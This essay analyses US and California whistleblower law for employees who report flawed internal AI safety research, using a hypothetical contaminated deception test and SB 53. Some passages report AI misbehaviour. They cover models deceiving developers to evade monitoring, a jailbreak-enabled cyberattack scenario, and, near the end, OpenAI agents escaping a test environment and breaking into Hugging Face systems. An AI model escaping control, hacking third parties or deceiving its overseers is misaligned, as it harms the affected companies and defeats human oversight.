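# Whistleblower Protections and Flawed Internal AI Safety Research

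## What whistleblower law protects and how a safety claim can be flawed

Whistleblower protection is employment law that forbids employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing, or in some places danger, to certain recipients. A report that meets the legal conditions is called a protected disclosure, and retaliation is any dismissal, demotion, threat or other harm that an employer imposes because of it. In the United States, Congress has passed these protections one sector at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy in 1978, federal employment in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Protections specific to artificial intelligence are newer, and some are still bills.

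Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a computing threshold set by statute, tell the public how dangerous their models are and how well the safeguards work. Much of what they publish rests on their own tests, which outsiders can rarely repeat. Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. Other ways of getting the information, such as mandatory outside audits, mostly did not exist in the United States when they wrote. The public's knowledge of these risks therefore depends heavily on whether an employee who knows that a safety test was bad can report it and keep her job.

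### How the research behind a claim can fail

An internal safety claim is a developer's statement about a model's risks or safeguards, based on the developer's own research and tests. For example, to support the claim that a model does not deceive its users, a team writes scenarios in which lying would help the model finish its task, runs the model through them, grades each answer as honest or dishonest, and counts the results. Someone then summarizes the count for publication. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

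The test can be contaminated. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, and if these include the test scenarios or close copies of them, a good score may show only that the model gives the right answers to those particular questions. This is especially bad for a test of deception, which is meant to show how the model behaves in conversations that nobody scripted.

The report can be selective. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a one-in-twenty chance of passing any version of a test by luck. A team that runs twenty independent versions has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one pass. If the published report describes that pass and leaves out the other nineteen runs, it will mislead the reader even if every sentence in it is true.

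AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do the research without anyone checking it. An agent can write the scenarios, run them, grade the answers and draft the summary. If the grading agent counts evasive answers as honest ones, the error affects every result. The conclusion might still be right, but if no person has read even a sample of the transcripts, nobody at the company can vouch for it, and an employee who objects may have good reason to be suspicious but no proof.

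Managers can also publish a result they know is wrong. This is more a failure of honesty than of method, and existing law handles it better than the other kinds of flaw.

A hypothetical case has three versions. In each, a researcher at a frontier developer examines the test behind the claim that a model does not deceive its users. She finds that AI agents ran most of the test and that the test items had leaked into the training data. In version A, the company has published the claim, and her managers knew about both problems at the time. In version B, the company has also published the claim, but her managers believe in good faith that the leak was too small to matter and that the agents' work was good enough. In version C, the company uses the model only in-house and has published no claim about it, but colleagues rely on the test result, which is kept in an internal file.

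The research is equally bad in all three versions. They differ in the managers' state of mind and in whether anyone outside the company has received a false statement. Most of the older law depends on those two things, and hardly at all on the quality of the research.

### Five questions

Whether the law protects the researcher depends on who she is, what she reports, how strongly she believes it, whom she tells, and what remedy she has if the company punishes her anyway.

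Some whistleblower statutes cover only employees, while others also cover former employees and contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* favours the broader coverage for the AI industry, since outside firms that test and audit models are well placed to notice new risks. Depending on the statute, a report may have to concern a breach of law, a particular kind of fraud or a danger to the public. Statutes may protect reports made to the company itself or to a public authority, but few protect reports made to the public.

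The common standard is reasonable belief. A discloser who turns out to be mistaken is still protected if a reasonable person with the same information could have believed the report. This matters for contested research such as version B, where the managers disagree in good faith and the researcher may be wrong about the leak. But her reasonable belief has to concern something the statute covers. If it covers only breaches of law, she can be right that the test is worthless and still have no protection, because she has no reason to think that running a worthless test breaks any law.

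The usual remedies are reinstatement, back pay and legal costs, sometimes with an added penalty. The court must also decide whether the report was the real reason for the dismissal, which is often the hardest issue for the employee.

### American law before the AI statutes

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI describes their protections as a patchwork of state statutes, federal statutes for particular industries or subjects, and doctrines that judges have developed. Courts in most states won't let an employer fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Even with a lawyer's help, it is hard to predict whether a given report qualifies for this protection, which makes it unreliable for someone deciding whether to speak.

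Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, and LawAI regards section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their staff. The section, as reproduced by FindLaw, applies to employers generally and protects an employee who gives information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a federal, state or local statute, rule or regulation.

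The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of a safety researcher's job, as it usually is for someone who runs safety tests. It also covers retaliation against an employee who the employer believes "may disclose" something, so a company can't avoid the law by dismissing her before she contacts the regulator. The employer faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, payable to the employee, and the court can award her attorney's fees. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, the employer may also have to reinstate her and pay lost wages.

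Section 1102.5 protects her fairly well in version A, where the managers knew. Federal and Californian law both prohibit deceptive statements to consumers, so she has reasonable cause to suspect a violation if the company tells customers that its model does not deceive them while knowing that the test does not show this. Her case is harder in version B. Some consumer-protection rules also cover honest misstatements, but she would have to explain why she thought the claim was misleading when qualified colleagues thought it was true. In version C, the company has told the public nothing, so she has no violation to report and section 1102.5 does not protect her, unless some other rule governs how the company tests models for its own use.

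Securities law offers another route when investors are involved. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects whistleblowers under section 1514A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section applies to companies that have registered a class of securities or must file reports under the Securities Exchange Act, and to subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent's consolidated statements. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or a violation of federal law on fraud against shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator.

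An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and can take the case to federal court if there is no final decision within another 180 days. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and her costs. No contract can waive these rights, and no agreement signed before the dispute can force her into private arbitration.

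The range of AI developers this covers has changed recently. Google DeepMind has long belonged to a listed company, Alphabet. SpaceX, the parent of the developer xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still private at that point and reportedly considering a listing in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Unless OpenAI has registered securities for some other reason, a researcher there would have different federal rights from a researcher at one of the other companies who had the same evidence about the same tests.

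For the people it covers, Sarbanes-Oxley fits version A, where a company knowingly publishes a false claim that investors or customers may rely on. It fits version B poorly because fraud ordinarily requires intent to deceive, and the managers have none. In version C, she has something to report under the law only if the company has also falsely told its investors that it tests its in-house models properly.

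The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added a ban on retaliation that is not limited to companies listed on a stock exchange. The ban, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of whistleblowers* (2020), begins with the words "No employer". But the Code defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws, in the manner the SEC's rules require. On that wording, a researcher who tells only her manager does not count. Dodd-Frank also lets the SEC pay for information. Bullock and Arnold report that it has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, and they take this as evidence that regulators learn a lot from insiders even in a heavily supervised industry.

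Secrecy law complicates all of these routes. Test items, transcripts and training records will often be trade secrets, information that has economic value because its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. California's section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. A researcher might therefore be safe describing the leaked test items to a regulator but much less safe handing them over. Without the items, the regulator may find it hard to judge whether she is right.

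Federal law offers partial protection. Since 2016, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity covers employees, contractors, and consultants. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from an employee who never received the notice.

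The immunity protects her from a trade-secret claim, but not from dismissal. It does not excuse unlawful access to files. It also depends on a suspected violation of law, so in version C she could not safely show the government the secret evidence even if she were willing to lose her job.

New York goes further. Section 740 of its Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current employees. It protects them when they report a practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". An earlier version, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, required an actual violation that also created such a danger. Now either ground is enough, and a reasonable belief is protected even if it is mistaken.

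Before going to a public body, the New York employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the company would destroy or conceal evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. Version A fits the last of these exceptions fairly well. Her remedies include reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for willful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages. But if the court finds that her suit had no basis in law or fact, it can order her to pay the employer's legal fees.

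In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that state laws generally protect only reports of illegality, and they name New York as the only exception. Illinois is also an exception, because its law has protected good-faith reports of danger to employees, public health or safety since 1 January 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's published text. Neither law is much use to someone who works in San Francisco. Even in New York, version C would be a close call, because the researcher has found only that nobody knows whether the model deceives people, which is weaker than finding that it does.

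### Lawful danger and the events of 2024

Legislators tied protection to illegality partly because it gives everyone a fixed standard. A court can identify a breach of law, and the public has already decided, through its legislature, that it wants to hear about such breaches. Danger is a matter of degree, and people who work on AI disagree enormously about how much there is. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. LawAI adds that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. Both favour protecting reports of serious danger made through confidential channels to government or inside the company.

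The fixed point assumes that the law has kept up, which is doubtful. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own evaluation finds that a new model, after some jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to circumvent, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and they doubt that an employee who reported it confidentially to a government agency would have any recourse if fired. They wrote this before California passed SB 53, which protects some reports about frontier models but sets a threshold of catastrophic risk. Their example is close to version A, and it suggests that a cautious employee would not want to stake her career on the consumer-protection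 argument made above.

Carelessness is even harder to bring under whistleblower law. Luskin's example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024, which employees reported to the press. In most places, it is not an offence for a company to rush through its own safety protocol. She would like the law to protect reports that a developer has not followed its own protocols. That would cover a good deal of flawed research, but it would also give companies a reason to write vaguer protocols.

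Until 2024 this was mostly a concern for employment lawyers. That May, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity (company shares they had already earned). According to LawAI, the terms would have barred former staff for life from criticising OpenAI, even using facts that were already public.

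Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level generality, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues value the equity at stake at nearly $2 million. He did not lose it, although Quartz reported at the time that he had, because press coverage embarrassed OpenAI into backing down. The company apologised, said that it would not enforce the provisions, and promised to drop them from future contracts. No court had ruled on the agreements, and Bullock and Arnold observe that nothing in the law stopped another developer from writing similar ones.

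On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI, according to Time, and six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and "the adequacy of their protective measures", but have only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. They said ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

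The signatories asked companies, rather than legislators, to commit to four principles: no agreements that forbid risk-related criticism; a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body; a culture that allows open criticism so long as trade secrets stay protected; and no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The last principle goes well beyond California's section 1102.5, Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and New York's section 740, none of which includes newspapers among the recipients of protected disclosures. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate internal and official process where one exists, but they thought none existed at the time.

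OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC, in a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley's office later obtained. According to Luskin's summary, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required workers to keep violations confidential, give up any whistleblower award, and get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

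The complaint was about contracts that were arguably illegal, because an SEC rule prohibits agreements that impede reports to the SEC. The existing system was suited to that complaint but not to the safety concerns that had made people want to speak. A researcher with evidence of a contaminated deception test could have told the SEC that her exit agreement was unlawful, but she would have had much more trouble finding an agency to which she could safely report the contamination.

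Agreements like these can also weaken the protection of a statute that does apply. Sarbanes-Oxley does not let employees waive its protections by contract. California's section 1102.5 prohibits any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents disclosure, but LawAI, analyzing the same words in an early draft of SB 53, thought they probably would not cover an individual nondisclosure agreement that did not stem from a wider company policy. A court might well refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but she has to decide whether to speak before any court has reviewed it. In remarks published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley said that AI whistleblowers had already come to him, and he complained that nondisclosure agreements keep people who know something is wrong from coming to Congress.

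## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. One part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (the Transparency Act), requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and forbids them to make misleading statements about it. Another part adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Transparency Act. Which flawed research an employee can safely report therefore depends largely on what the Transparency Act makes illegal.

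*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in combined revenue with their affiliates in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. Models have kept growing since then, so the list is probably longer now.

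### Who counts as a covered employee

Section 1107 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
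- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definition depends on an employee's job rather than her knowledge. A researcher who tests models for deception has a good argument that she is responsible for assessing the last kind of incident. An engineer on the training-data team who notices that the test items have leaked may know just as much about the flaw but have no responsibility for the risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the words probably cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety. A court may have to decide how broadly to read them, since they could include anyone who works on information security or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk.

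The definition excludes contractors, although developers often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Some contractors may still be able to argue that they are covered. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a note to employers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points to California's broad rules on who is an employee and when two companies jointly employ the same person. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one developer over a long period could argue that she is an employee. Neither argument would be much help to an outside firm that runs a single evaluation.

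### What she can report

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses either that the developer has violated the Transparency Act or that its work, even if legal, creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity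 of the federal government and information already public in much the same form.

The Institute for Law & AI observes that under these limits, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and a risk of several hundred might not either if the deaths occurred at different times and through separate channels. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. New York's general whistleblower law has no comparable minimum number of deaths.

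The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how the bill changed before it passed, reads the protection even more narrowly, reporting that employees usually have none until someone has died or been injured. The text does not support this. Section 1107.1 protects reports of danger, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that may happen in future. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list serves a separate purpose, determining who is a covered employee and which incidents the company must report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, told the newspaper that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much harm a safety problem would cause. The law requires the employee to have only reasonable cause for their belief. But the belief must be about a specific danger above a numerical threshold, and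 Rosenberg is surely right that such a demanding requirement will put people off.

SB 53's protection for reporting a specific danger is a particularly bad fit for flawed research. A contaminated test shows that the company does not know how dangerous its model is. The model might still be harmless, so an employee who has found only the contamination will struggle to point to a specific danger. She will usually do better to report a violation.

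### When flawed research breaks the law

The Transparency Act forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The Act also forbids a large developer from misleading anyone about whether it is following its frontier AI framework, the document in which it must publish its procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

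The developer avoids liability only if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. Managers who sincerely believe a claim still break the law if the claim was unreasonable given the evidence they had. This reasonableness requirement is the main difference from the fraud laws, which depend chiefly on what the managers knew, and it makes the quality of the research legally relevant. However, the Transparency Act contains no standard for a sound safety test. A court would have to judge reasonableness from facts such as how much of the test had leaked, whether anyone had tried the model on fresh questions, and whether a person had read any of the transcripts that the AI agents graded.

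Whether the Transparency Act covers a statement also depends on its subject. "Our model does not deceive its users" could be about ordinary chatbot honesty, which the Act does not regulate. It becomes a claim about catastrophic risk if the company offers it as evidence that the model will not evade human control. Large developers have to put such claims in writing, because with each new model they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can do this in a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a release.

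Bad research can also break the law without any false statement, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework promises that people will check automated grading and nobody does, the company has violated the law even if its published results are correct. This requirement is weak because the company writes the framework and can limit its obligations by promising little. The company must describe its approach to ten topics, including the use of third parties to assess risk, but the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

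### Versions A, B and C under SB 53

Suppose that the company in the hypothetical case is a large frontier developer, that it treats the deception result as part of its catastrophic-risk assessment, and that the researcher is a covered employee.

In version A, the managers knew that the test items had leaked and that AI agents had done most of the work unsupervised, so they cannot claim good faith. If the flaws are serious enough to make the published claim materially misleading, the company has violated the Transparency Act, and section 1107.1 protects the researcher who reports it. She does not have to show that an investor or customer relied on the claim, or that anyone is likely to die.

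In version B, the managers honestly thought the leak was too small to matter. If 5 of 200 test items had leaked and the score was the same without them, their view was reasonable and there is no violation. If 120 had leaked and nobody had rerun the test, it would be hard to call the published claim reasonable. Most real disputes will fall between these two cases.

In version B, the researcher has less to prove than a prosecutor would, since she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the claim was misleading and unreasonable. A court could find that the managers acted reasonably and that she was also reasonable to doubt them. The company would then have broken no law by publishing the claim, but it would break the law if it fired her for reporting it. Before 2026, she would have had much less legal protection. However, the company can cite the qualified colleagues who approved the result,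 both to defend its claim and to attack her reasons for doubting it.

In Version C, where the company uses the model in-house and has published nothing about it, the researcher has a better chance than she had under the older law. The ban on misleading statements is not expressly limited to public ones, though a court might hesitate to apply it to a file that only colleagues read. She gets more help from the requirement that a large developer send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If that summary relies on the worthless result, the company has made a statement to the state, and she can report it much as she would a published claim. She can also report a failure to follow the framework, which must cover risks from internal use. If the bad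 test breaches no promise in the framework and the company doesn't use it in anything it sends the state, she has to show a specific danger, which she probably can't do.

### Protection for everyone else

The Institute for Law & AI writes that all employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53. Section 1107.1(a) protects only covered employees, but section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a violation of a state statute, which includes the Transparency Act. The drafters confirmed this in section 1107.1(j)(1), which preserves the right of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations under section 1102.5 (codified text in Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025).

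So the training-data engineer can safely report version A. But unlike covered employees, who can use both sections, she cannot rely on either if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Covered employees of frontier developers | All employees |
| Subject of the report | A breach of the Transparency Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of any federal, state or local law |
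| Recipients outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
| Silencing terms it forbids | Rules, regulations, policies and contracts | Rules, regulations and policies |
| Trade secrets | No exception in the text | Does not apply to an employer's action over a breach of trade-secret confidentiality |

The difference over trade secrets could matter to an employee who needs to hand over leaked test items as proof. Section 1107.1 forbids a developer to enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from giving "information" to the Attorney General, and it makes no exception for trade secrets. Under that wording, she could hand over the items as well as describe them, although a cautious lawyer would want a court to confirm this reading.

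### Whom she can tell, and what her contract can forbid

A covered employee can report internally to a person with authority over her or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She can report externally to the Attorney General or "a federal authority", a term the law does not define. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) says it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It must mean California's, because the Transparency Act requires the Attorney General to report to the California Legislature on disclosures by covered employees. The federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

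The law does not protect disclosures to the public, even in an emergency. The list of recipients in section 1107.1 also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which is strange, since developers must send their incident reports there. An employee can report a violation to the Office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency, but she has to report a danger that breaks no law to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that such reports will achieve much, because no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law.

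Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The law governing the hotline requires officials to keep the caller's identity and information confidential during their initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Institute for Law & AI overlooks this law when it complains that external channels have no confidentiality requirement. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public-records requests. The Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, security or the public.

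SB 53 also covers individual nondisclosure agreements, which section 1102.5 may not reach. Section 1107.1 adds the word "contract" to the prohibition, and it separately bars developers from making any contract that stops a covered employee from using section 1102.5. A developer therefore cannot lawfully have its safety researchers promise not to report a misleading system card to the Attorney General.

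SB 53 would not have voided OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements entirely. A non-disparagement clause can still stop a researcher from criticizing the company in public if it allows disclosures to the Attorney General and the other listed recipients. The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 has no provision on companies that take back employees' equity. A threat to cancel someone's shares if she goes to the Attorney General looks like retaliation, but the chapter does not mention former employees, who are the most likely to face such a threat.

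A developer can tell employees about these rights either by displaying a notice at all times in every workplace, with an equivalent notice for new and remote covered employees, or by writing to each covered employee at least once a year and making sure that she acknowledges the letter. To send the annual letter, the company has to decide who is covered, and an employee who has received one will have good evidence if the company later denies that she was covered.

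### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers or violations of the Transparency Act. It must update the person who made the report each month on the investigation and the company's response, so it needs a way to reply to anonymous reports. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

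The internal channel could work well for research flaws, which colleagues are better placed to understand than a government lawyer. If the researcher in version B reports that the deception test is contaminated, the directors should hear about it within three months, even if her manager thinks the problem is trivial. She will also learn from the monthly updates whether anyone has rerun the test, and if nobody has, she can go to the Attorney General. She does not have to use the internal channel first.

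Anonymity is harder to guarantee. Only a few people may know that a particular test was contaminated, so the content of a report can identify its source. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not expressly stop a company from trying to find out who made a report. The law also does not define a "reasonable" process. A company could put its in-house lawyers in charge, and they would owe their duty to the company.

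Under SB 53, an employee can use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. If she reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion and the company identifies her and fires her, she may have no claim, even though she used the channel as the law intended.

### If the company retaliates

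In court, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate and independent reasons. For example, a company might lay off an employee along with a tenth of her department, two months after she reported a contaminated test. A manager's message complaining about her report might be enough to show that it contributed. The company would then need strong evidence, such as a layoff list it drew up before she reported. This rule helps the employee a great deal because the company holds most of the records about its own motives.

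She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case is pending. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

The financial remedies are less clear. The court can award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Luskin criticizes the law because it does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and does not stop companies from requiring private arbitration. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees can sue for damages for any harm they suffer, and SB 53's remedies are in addition to those under other laws. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 left the state's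 penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation. A large developer that makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is up to a hundred times the penalty for retaliating against an employee who reports the statement.

### How the Legislature narrowed the bill

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report compared AI developers with the tobacco companies that had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the report recommended whistleblower protection for contractors and third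 parties as well as employees.

Early drafts of SB 53 partly provided for this. In early September 2025, after the Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, legislators amended it heavily. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries, which developers now send to the Office of Emergency Services.

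These changes leave more of the checking to employees. Without an audit or a public assessment of in-house models, an insider may be the only person able to compare the company's summary with the research behind it. The amendments also removed protection for outside evaluators who might have noticed a discrepancy between the two.

Another September amendment, which got less attention but matters just as much for research, added the exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Without it, a materially misleading claim would have been a violation whatever the managers believed, and the researcher in version B would have had a far simpler case. Still, there is a good argument for the exception. Safety testing is an immature science, and a developer that risked a penalty for every reasonable mistake would probably publish as little as it could.

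Several early supporters regretted the result. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that narrowing the group of protected people threatened transparency in a lightly regulated industry. Luskin calls the law's definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects them to produce endless litigation. Wiener described protection for people who report lawful but unsafe practices as "a very bold new step", but the newspaper reported that aviation, motor-vehicle and rail workers already had it under laws that also cover contractors.

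The bill's backers have said less about the amendments. Wiener could not recall the details when the newspaper asked him, and his office would not name the organizations involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest defence. He said that if the law protected too many people, more of them would use it unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously.

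The trade-secret argument is less convincing because the law does not protect leaks to the press. A contractor with the same rights as a covered employee could disclose information only to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the company itself, none of which is a competitor. Gandhi's point about unfair use is stronger. A wider law would bring more weak complaints, and more people who were about to lose their jobs anyway would try to claim its protection. Legislators seem to have accepted that drawback in other industries.

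### The law in 2026

An early public accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose system card OpenAI published on 5 February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI placed in the "high" cybersecurity category of its safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against risks such as deception and the sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework.

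OpenAI disputed this, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations" (indirect tests), and that its internal experts had confirmed this. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

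The Midas Project had to argue from published documents, which do not settle the matter. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", but also describes a user who steers the model as it works. The proxy evaluations were internal research, so an employee who had run them could judge much better than a watchdog whether they were good enough. If she had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's account of them was misleading, section 1107.1 would have protected her in telling the Attorney General. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

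A much larger controversy began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, not including California's, sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve any internal complaints about safeguards for model testing (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also demanded that it take no adverse action against staff for protected whistleblowing or for "reporting any unlawful or harmful activities". "Harmful" covers far more than SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, but a letter cannot give employees the right to sue.

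California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it had in fact "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. The case resembles version A if OpenAI ignored the signs, and is closer to version B if it missed them.

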